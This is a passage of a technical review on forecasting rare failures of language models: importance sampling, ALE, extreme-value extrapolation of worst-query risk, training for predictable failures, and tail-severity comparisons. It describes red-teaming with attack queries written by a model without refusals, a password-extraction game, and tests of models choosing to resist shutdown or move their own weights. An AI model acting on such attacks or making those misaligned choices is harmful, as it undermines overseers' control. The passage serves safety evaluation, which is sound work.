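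Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed the idea further and checked the probabilities themselves. They compared a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then exaggerated the difference in the unsafe direction. A strength of −1 gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the model before that training, and higher values give models that are less safe still. An automatic scan, which needs no graded answers, finds a strength at which failures are common but their rate hasn't begun to level off.

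In the researchers' main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. With the dial set to 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. To extrapolate, ALE also needs the slope at that setting, which is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate falls as the dial is turned down. The researchers estimate it from the same 124 failures. For each one, they calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability changes with the dial, and they average the results. The expected value of this average is exactly the slope, but an average over 124 sampled failures only approximates it.

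ALE then assumes that this slope stays the same down to the original model. If the slope were 1.5, for example, the failure rate at −1 would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this result by a factor of 2.3.

The assumption held fairly well. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three of the count. The lowest failure rates were a few in 100,000. Counting failures that rare directly can take hundreds of thousands of graded answers. Each estimate took about 1,000, plus a larger number of ungraded answers.

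### Failures that the altered model rarely writes

Importance sampling can go badly wrong when a model fails in more than one way. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and another with probability 9 in 10,000, so the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The altered model gives the first kind 20% of the time, but the second only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers will miss the second kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 0.5% of cases, the second kind will usually appear once, with a weight of 90, and the estimate will jump to about 18%, which is 180 times too high. The estimates still average out to the true rate, but almost every one is far from it. The usual low estimate also looks reliable, because the 100 or so failures behind it may all have similar weights.

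*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the altered model fails much more often than the original. Reichherzer and colleagues measured its effect on longer coding tasks, where a program can be insecure in several ways. They checked what share of the original model's failures also appeared among the altered model's. The table shows six of their twelve cases. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

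| Share of the original model's failures that the altered model also produced | Failure rate by direct count | Importance sampling estimate ÷ direct count | ALE estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 in 100,000 | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 10 in 100,000 | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 110 in 100,000 | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 390 in 100,000 | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 19 in 100,000 | 1.08 | 1.88 |

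The direct counts are rough, as each is based on only 5 to 29 failures. Still, importance sampling gave estimates up to 77 times too low when the altered model didn't reproduce the original's failures, but it was the better method when the altered model reproduced nearly all of them. ALE avoided most of the large errors because it relies on the trend in the failure rate rather than the particular failures in the sample, but it was still off by a factor of five or more in two of these cases.

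A tester can't know the values in the first column in advance, because calculating them requires the direct count that these methods are meant to replace. Repeating the estimate with models altered in different ways is a partial safeguard. Reichherzer and colleagues note that activation steering, for example, might produce failures that their own method rarely produces. If the estimates disagree widely, at least one of them is wrong, but even estimates that agree could all be missing the same failure.

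### Longer tasks and limited budgets

Most of these methods need access that only developers and people testing open models have. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the full token probabilities from two versions of the model. The methods that need only the model's answers have so far measured only reading difficulty, length and repetition, which are easy to score and mostly harmless.

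The tests also mainly involved small models and single answers. Angell and colleagues left out conversations with several turns and models that reason at length before answering, because of the computing required, but they show how to extend the formula to both. For a conversation, the tester also needs to simulate the user and multiply the weights of all the model's turns. But a model that works on a task for hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a product of that many ratios could be extremely unstable. It is unclear whether importance sampling can work for such tasks without a much better way to choose the altered model.

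Even for single answers, testers with thousands of prompts have to choose which ones to examine closely. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple statistical model on the results of five answers per prompt, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that went on to fail at least once in 150 answers for Qwen, and 18.7% for Google's Gemma 3n E4B. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. The ranking doesn't estimate failure probabilities, and most of the prompts that later failed were outside the top 10%, but it takes little compute and can help testers choose where to use more compute-intensive methods.

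None of these methods replaces ordinary sampling. If a model answers a query 10,000 times without a failure, the rule of three limits its elicitation probability to about 3 in 10,000, counting every kind of failure the grader would recognise. An importance sampling estimate of one in a million for the same query does not lower that limit, because it may miss failures that the altered model rarely writes. For the one-in-a-million standard for weapon instructions, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples would reduce the 3 million attempts to between 150,000 and 300,000, but the result would then also depend on the altered model producing every important kind of failure.

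## Extrapolating from the worst cases seen in testing

A developer who has measured the elicitation probability of 1,000 test queries still has to estimate the highest probability among the next million. Similarly, flood engineers may have 50 years of water levels and need to know how high a dike must be to hold back a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (2017) links the wide use of statistics for such hazards to the flood of February 1953, which struck the Netherlands, England and Belgium.

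These statistics come from extreme value theory, which describes maxima and tails much as the central limit theorem describes averages. The average of many independent measurements nearly always follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual measurements. Similarly, if the distribution of the highest measurement, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape belongs to one of only three families, named after Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet.

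Which family applies depends on the tail of the original measurements. In the Weibull family, the tail ends at a ceiling. In the Gumbel family, it has no ceiling that matters in practice, but high values become rarer exponentially or faster. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives the exponential and normal distributions as examples. In the Fréchet family, high values become rarer much more slowly, so a new record can be many times the old one. The table shows the value that one measurement in 100, 1,000 or 1 million exceeds, for one distribution from each family.

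| Family | Example | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | All values from 0 to 4.65 are equally likely | 4.60 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Gumbel | The chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ | 4.61 | 6.91 | 13.8 |
| Fréchet | The chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x above 1) | 4.64 | 10 | 100 |

The three distributions nearly agree at 1 in 100, but at 1 in a million the highest value is more than 20 times the lowest.

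A single formula covers all three families. Its shape parameter is negative for Weibull, zero for Gumbel and positive for Fréchet, so the data can determine the family, as *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) points out. But small samples are often not enough to determine it. According to *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, many statisticians therefore choose a family in advance, to avoid a range of estimates for the parameter that includes both positive and negative values. This gives a more definite answer, but one that can be badly wrong far from the data if the chosen family is wrong.

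### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family. They first convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher probability gives a higher score. They then keep only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for a rarity of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about 1 in 100.

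Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. If the tail is of the Gumbel type, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line for high enough scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To find the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

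Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which is a slip.) The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q)) turns the result back into a probability.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.0001. For simplicity, we fit the line to these two points alone, which gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
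|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |
| 1 in 10 million (forecast) | −0.60 | 0.16 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 10 million queries would produce a failure about one in every six times it was sent.

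Readers can check the table by hand. The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a factor of 1.5 when the queries became ten times rarer. Extending the line means assuming the same shrinkage for every further factor of ten, which gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, then 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. The exponent gets closer to zero but never reaches it, so the forecast stays below 1. A line through log p would instead multiply the probability by 100 at each step, reaching 1 at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 100 at 1 in a million.

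The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measured points. In the example, the forecast for the 1-in-10-million query would be 0.07 if the probability for the 1-in-1,000 query were halved, and 0.29 if it were doubled.

Jones and colleagues expect a straight line on this scale partly by analogy with training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. That error is an average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Looking for the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, so adding queries might have a similar effect to adding computing power. This analogy makes the line plausible, but the case for it rests mainly on experiments.

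The same line forecasts all three measures of risk from the first section. The worst-query risk among n queries is the line's probability at Q(n). For the behaviour frequency, the researchers find the rarity at which the line crosses the chosen threshold, which in the example is about 1 in 2.4 billion for a threshold of one half. For the aggregate risk, they simulate deployments, taking the probabilities of common queries from the test and those of rarer queries from the line.

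If the example's line also held for common queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million. If a model answered 100,000 queries once each, the chance of at least one failure would then be about 12%, although the worst of those queries is forecast to have only a 1.7% chance of producing one. About nine-tenths of the overall risk would come from the worst 1 in 1,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains on average one of those.

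### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the information out of another model. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, used them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and then checked the forecast against those other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

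Collecting enough answers to so many queries would have taken too much compute. In most experiments, the researchers instead calculated how likely the model was to write a specific sentence containing the key information, or a keyword in that sentence. This calculation takes only one run of the model per query, however small the probability is.

They compared their method with a baseline they call log-normal, which fits a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and extends it into the tail. The baseline therefore predicts the worst cases mainly from ordinary ones. The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

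| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, even though the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. A developer has little reason to care whether the worst query has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 test queries instead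 of 100, the line's average error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, but that figure is slightly off for their own method, which forecasts the probability level that one query in n exceeds. Even if a tester knew that level exactly, the worst of n random queries would exceed it 63% of the time. The line's forecasts therefore lean towards caution more than a comparison of 34% with 50% suggests.

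The difference between the methods was much larger for behaviour frequency. The baseline's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, mostly because they were too low. Where the tail is steep, a modest error in the curve's height causes a huge error in the rarity at which it crosses a threshold. Much of the line's error came from chance in which queries were in the test, while the baseline's was mostly systematic. Averaging forecasts from many random test sets halved the line's error, to about 0.4, but only reduced the baseline's from 3.7 to 3.5.

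This is good evidence that typical cases are a poor guide to the worst ones, with two reservations. First, the baseline differs from the line in the shape it assumes as well as in the scores it uses. A normal curve is also in the Gumbel family, but it becomes nearly straight only very far into the tail. Second, the baseline uses a precise elicitation probability for every query, which contains much more information than an ordinary average test result. A tester who knows only that 1,000 out of 1,000 answers were harmless can't use either method.

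A smaller experiment was closer to ordinary testing. The researchers counted how many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each query contained a keyword. They collected 100 answers per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword. Forecasts for the worst query among up to 10,000 were off by a factor of 1.5 on average (0.17 orders of magnitude), compared with a factor of 3 (0.47 orders of magnitude) when assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. In cases where the worst query in deployment failed more than half the time but none in the test did, the forecast exceeded one half 75% of the time.

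That 0.17 is not comparable with the 1.7 in the main experiment, because with at most 500 answers per query, the lowest nonzero probability that can be recorded is 0.002, which makes the range of possible errors much smaller. A keyword can also appear in a harmless answer. For lower probabilities, testers could use the less compute-intensive estimates from the previous section, as Angell and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu both suggest.

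Angell and colleagues also made their own forecasts without assuming any shape for the tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and predicted the other 70% well, but the random split made this easier because nearly every original request had some of its 25 paraphrases in each part. The formula also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the test, so it is suitable only when the deployment is not much larger than the test.

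### Misaligned choices

The experiments on misaligned choices involved no attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use. They covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, in many different tones. Under each prompt, the model being tested answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option, and the aim is to forecast how high it gets under the worst system prompt.

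The probabilities forecast by the line were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer mainly needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned option the more likely choice. In those cases the line's advantage was smaller, with average errors of 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choice between two written options might not reflect what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

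The researchers applied their forecasts to the choice facing a tester with a fixed budget, who can use a cheap model to write many attack queries or an expensive model to write fewer. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. They were right in 79% of the cases where the options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts tended to be too high, more so the further the researchers extended the line.

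In all these experiments, the deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, since this requires only "slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they could check, and the line is fitted to scores that span only one order of magnitude. The test and deployment queries also always came from the same source. The researchers suggest that developers could build tests from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it.

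### Where the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the method's errors come from noise, the curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of input that the test happened to miss.

The forecast is noisy because the line depends on just ten scores, which vary by chance. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. The forecast also tends to be too high because of how the method assigns rarities. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score in a random sample of that size is about a 1-in-1,800 event. The tenth highest is only about 5% rarer than the method assumes. The ten scores therefore span a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so the forecast rises too steeply. This probably explains some of the overestimates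 that Jones and colleagues noticed. A different rule for assigning rarities can remove the bias, but not the noise.

The straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line beyond the tested range, and too low if they rise faster. In the worked example, a normal curve through the same two measured points gives a probability of 0.05 at 1 in 10 million, compared with 0.16 from the straight line. A test of 1,000 queries would rarely show which forecast is right.

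If the test misses a rare kind of input, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a very large factor. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 in the example uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the trick, in which case the line describes only the other queries. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the trick will probably turn up about twice. The forecast for the worst query is 0.017, but the true value is 0.9. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this problem if the test contains only common inputs and the model's behaviour on them reveals little about how it handles rare ones.

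Some forecasts were also far too low with real prompts. A test on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. It covered eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma family, these underestimates were a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

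These errors are probably larger than a careful tester would see. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest tests by Jones and colleagues, and the errors are for the deployment size that gave each model its worst result. Forecasts of reply length and of a standard toxicity rating were instead too high on average. In another experiment with offensive first words, on the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum extended the line to ten times as many prompts as were in the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that some of these scores approach a ceiling just beyond the range of the test, but their checks were inconclusive. A tester therefore can't expect a fixed safety margin to work for other behaviours or test sizes.

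All these errors can occur even when the test and the deployment draw on the same mix of inputs. A change in the mix adds another, and it need not be a large change. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have an arbitrarily large difference between their worst cases. In their construction, a deployment of N inputs contains on average two from a much riskier source. With a million inputs, two cases barely affect the overall comparison, but they determine the maximum. (Whether models with equal averages really have different tails is the subject of the next section.)

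### Training a model to be predictable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part, which stands in for the test, and a large part, which stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small part, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

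Training can make a model easier to forecast by making it behave worse. In one experiment, a version of this training reduced the forecasts' average squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore adjusts a score only if doing so would lower it.

The researchers tested this version in a game where the model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the attacks were moderately difficult, but about 1 in 300 was a much stronger attack that the researchers had optimised against the model. A test of 44 attacks usually contained none of the strong ones, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of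 almost 60, and was now off by a factor of less than 2. Training the model directly against leaks or applying a fixed correction to the forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In the second setting, a program moves through a grid and has to avoid traps, which are common in a few rare layouts. The special training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14. Training the program to do its task better reduced it by a factor of 15, so the special training was no better here at making failures predictable. When the researchers also applied a fixed correction to the forecasts, the special training did better, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the ordinary training.

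Some versions of the remedy make a model safer than others. The main version also lowered the highest probability of a password leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks. Because the score covers only the first token of a reply, a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model under stricter instructions. The password appeared in 388 replies before training and in none after either the remedy or direct training against leaks. The remedy therefore does reduce risk in this game, but a developer could have achieved the same reduction without making the forecast a goal.

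Part of the improvement in the forecasts also comes simply from training pushing the highest scores closer together, so that even a badly fitted line makes only small errors. In some of the password runs, a measure that corrects for this showed no improvement. The forecasts in those runs were still more accurate, but because the tail had become narrower, not because it had become straighter.

The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts failed more obviously. The forecasts improved for all four model sizes, but the models had stopped working. Those the researchers examined answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour had measured the wrong point in the reply. Direct training against offensive words, with the same safeguard, also broke the models.

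Schwarzer and Niekum then developed a gentler version that keeps the scores close to their original values. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, so a typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by about half. The WildChat models gave normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. This version lowers the risk much less, and its main benefit is a better forecast. The forecast can improve safety if a developer uses it to decide whether to release a model or add safeguards.

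The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the training needs scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment it is meant to predict. The training can handle a known difference between test and deployment. In one experiment, the test contained only the mildest attacks and the deployment only other kinds, and the squared error still fell by a factor of almost 60. But the training had to include samples of those other kinds. If attackers later invent a method that was missing from the training, the model may be no more predictable on it than it was before the training.

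## Whether models with the same average have the same tail

Two models with the same average result can in principle have very different tails, and real models sometimes do. For example, the ranking of two models reversed when Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly. Four studies from 2026 compare larger groups of models, with conflicting results on how common such differences are.

### Measures of the tail

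Besides the average, researchers need a number that summarises the tail. One option is a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is the lowest level of harm that no more than 1% of answers exceed. Another is the mean harm of the worst 1% of answers, which financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk. The simplest of the three is a severity count, which is the number of answers at or above a given level of harm.

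Suppose two imaginary models, C and D, each give 100,000 answers.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that do 1 unit of harm | 0 | 4,950 |
| Answers that do 2 units of harm | 5,000 | 0 |
| Answers that do 101 units of harm | 0 | 50 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Mean harm per answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile of harm | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 2 | 6 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 2 | 51 |
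| Answers that do at least 100 units of harm | 0 | 50 |

The models have the same failure rate and the same mean harm, but only Model D does serious damage. The 99th percentile makes Model D look safer because its severe failures make up less than 1% of answers, so their size doesn't affect that percentile. The mean of the worst 1% includes them, along with 950 mild failures. All these figures come from the full 100,000 answers. A test of 1,000 answers would miss all of Model D's severe failures 61% of the time, and the model would then appear to do about half as much harm as Model C.

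The mean of the worst 1% also adds no information to the overall mean when failures are rare enough. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the share of imperfect results is smaller than the chosen tail, the overall mean determines the tail mean. For example, if only 0.5% of a model's answers do any harm, the worst 1% consists of all of those answers and an equal number of harmless ones. The mean harm in the worst 1% is therefore 100 times the overall mean harm, so two such models with the same average have the same worst-1% mean, however different their failures are.

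Even when failures are common, a model's worst cases may simply follow its average. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them also among the eleven, judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, and the researchers combined these judgements into one harm score. Ranking the models by their mean score on their worst 5% of prompts gives the same order as ranking them by their overall mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Their overall means are 0.46 and 0.45, and their worst-5% means are 3.5 and 3.8. These results hardly support the paper's conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. However, the worst 5% is about 45 prompts, which is not very far into the tail.

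### The severity of factual errors

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) found much larger differences. Its 21 open-weight models answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Each answer received a severity score from 0 (correct) to 4, in steps of half a point. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer built around the wrong law scores 3. A largely invented answer, such as a confident account of a court case that never happened, scores 4. Any score above 0 counts as an error, which is why the models' error rates were as high as 50% to 66%.

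Wang summarises the severity of a model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the number of earthquakes (here, errors) of at least magnitude m. The slope b describes how quickly severe errors become rarer. With a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer for each extra point of severity. With a slope of 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so the tail is heavier. An automatic procedure selects a cut-off for each model, and the slope describes only the errors at or above it.

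Two models count as different if their error rates are within 5 percentage points of each other and the 95% confidence intervals for their slopes don't overlap. By this standard, 85 of the 210 pairs differ when people score the answers, and 31 differ when other models do. Only about 120 pairs have model-scored error rates close enough to qualify, so 85 would be most of them.

The count of 31 is lower but easier to check. Two models other than the one being tested scored each answer. If their scores were within a point of each other, the final score was their average. Otherwise, a third judge scored the answer too, and the final score was the median. The judges were often too harsh. A person checked 340 answers that had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Wang attributes the higher human count to people separating severe errors from mild ones more clearly. Three people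 also scored 519 answers and agreed well with each other, but about 35 answers per model is too few to measure a slope precisely. The count of 85 relies on 186,521 "human-consensus" scores, but the paper explains very little about how people produced them.

The paper's main example is also weaker than it looks. When scored by the model judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have the same error rate, 58.6%, but slopes of 0.66 and 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are much more often severe. But each model made 17 errors with a score of 3 or higher in about 4,000 answers, and Ministral made 73 errors with a score of at least 2.5, compared to DeepSeek's 44. The slopes differ so much mainly because the cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. With a cut-off of 2.5 for both, the formula gives about 0.93 and 1.12, and there are too few errors to confirm a difference that small.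 With a cut-off of 0.5 for both, DeepSeek has the higher slope.

The severity counts are better evidence that tails can differ. Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Next-80B both got about 60% of the full set of questions wrong, and their slopes at the same cut-off are nearly equal (0.99 and 0.94). But Ministral made 231 errors with a score of at least 2.5, while Qwen3-Next made 106. Some of this gap could be because the judges were harsher on some models than on others. Still, Wang compared the counts directly and found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of errors scoring 3 or more. That number is probably somewhat too high, because the second judge often failed to return a score for several of the smaller models, and a single judge's scores are more likely to be extreme than an average of two.

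The slopes also gave poor predictions. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to forecast its number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models, and too low by more than that for the other 17. Harder questions made errors of every severity more common, an increase that could not be inferred from the slope on easy questions.

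### The tail index and five checks

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found no such difference between models in a test of toxic language. Zhou used the tail index, the shape parameter from the previous section, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails that end at a ceiling. To estimate it, a researcher picks a high threshold, keeps only the scores above it, and fits a curve to how far they exceed it. The index depends on how quickly scores become rarer beyond the threshold, not on how high the threshold is.

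Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 sentence openings from a public collection, RealToxicityPrompts. A program called Detoxify then rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou set five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. The models have practically equal means. It isn't enough that a test finds no difference, since a small test may find none even when there is one. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a narrow range around zero.
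2. The means of their worst 10% are practically equal, by the same kind of test.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The fitted curve matches the scores above the threshold.
5. Each model's tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

A pair that passed all five would count as different if the tail indices were more than 0.10 apart and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

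The checks prevented three false results. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. The curve fitted well, but each estimate relied on only 100 scores above the threshold, so the pilot failed the third check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

In the main runs, all four models at first seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2. But three failed the fourth check, because toxicity scores can't go above 1 and many of the highest were bunched just below it. Zhou therefore converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the indices then ranged from −0.18 to very close to 0, so the tails were light.

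The third false result appeared after this conversion. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139. The pair passed the first four checks but failed the fifth, because Qwen's index was quite different at nearby thresholds.

None of the six pairs in the final comparison met the standard. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both overall mean and worst-10% mean, but their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou concludes that the tail index adds no information here beyond those two means, but acknowledges that the result rests on one pair and doesn't show that there is no difference.

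The evidence is weaker still because the final threshold was the 99th percentile, which leaves only about 300 of each model's 30,000 scores, fewer than the third check requires. By the paper's own formula, reliably detecting a difference of Δ in the tail index takes about 15.7/Δ² scores above the threshold for each model, or 1,570 for a difference of 0.10. With 300 scores, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Smaller differences could still greatly change the probability of scores far above the threshold. For example, a score that has passed the threshold has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of exceeding it by ten times the curve's scale if the tail index is 0, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance if the index is 0.1.

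### Stable averages, changing answers

A model's average can also stay the same while its answers to particular questions change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. The table shows results for four models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns are in percentage points.

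| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in average accuracy | Average size of the change per question | Average drop on the worst-affected 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4% | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5% | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 have similar accuracy, and the extra text barely changes the average for either. But on the questions that the text affects most, Mistral's accuracy falls by about 50 percentage points. Improvements on other questions offset most of this drop in the average.

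Picking out the worst-affected questions exaggerates the drop, because some of them will have scored low in the 20 attempts by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the answers given without the extra text into two artificial conditions and measured the "drop" between them. For GPT-5.4, the raw drop was 22.0 points and chance alone produced 14.6, which leaves 7.4. They also chose the worst-affected questions using half of the attempts and measured the drop in the other half. This gave 10.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 58.0 for Mistral, so the large difference between the models remains.

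The affected questions were almost entirely different from one model to the next, so a developer can't use one model's failures to predict which questions another will fail. A model's answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions it had answered inconsistently before, but they changed in either direction.

In the main experiments, the models' step-by-step reasoning was off or set to the lowest level. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, although its performance on some questions still got much worse. The study also counts all wrong answers equally, so it shows where a model becomes unreliable but not how severe its mistakes are.

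### Why the results differ

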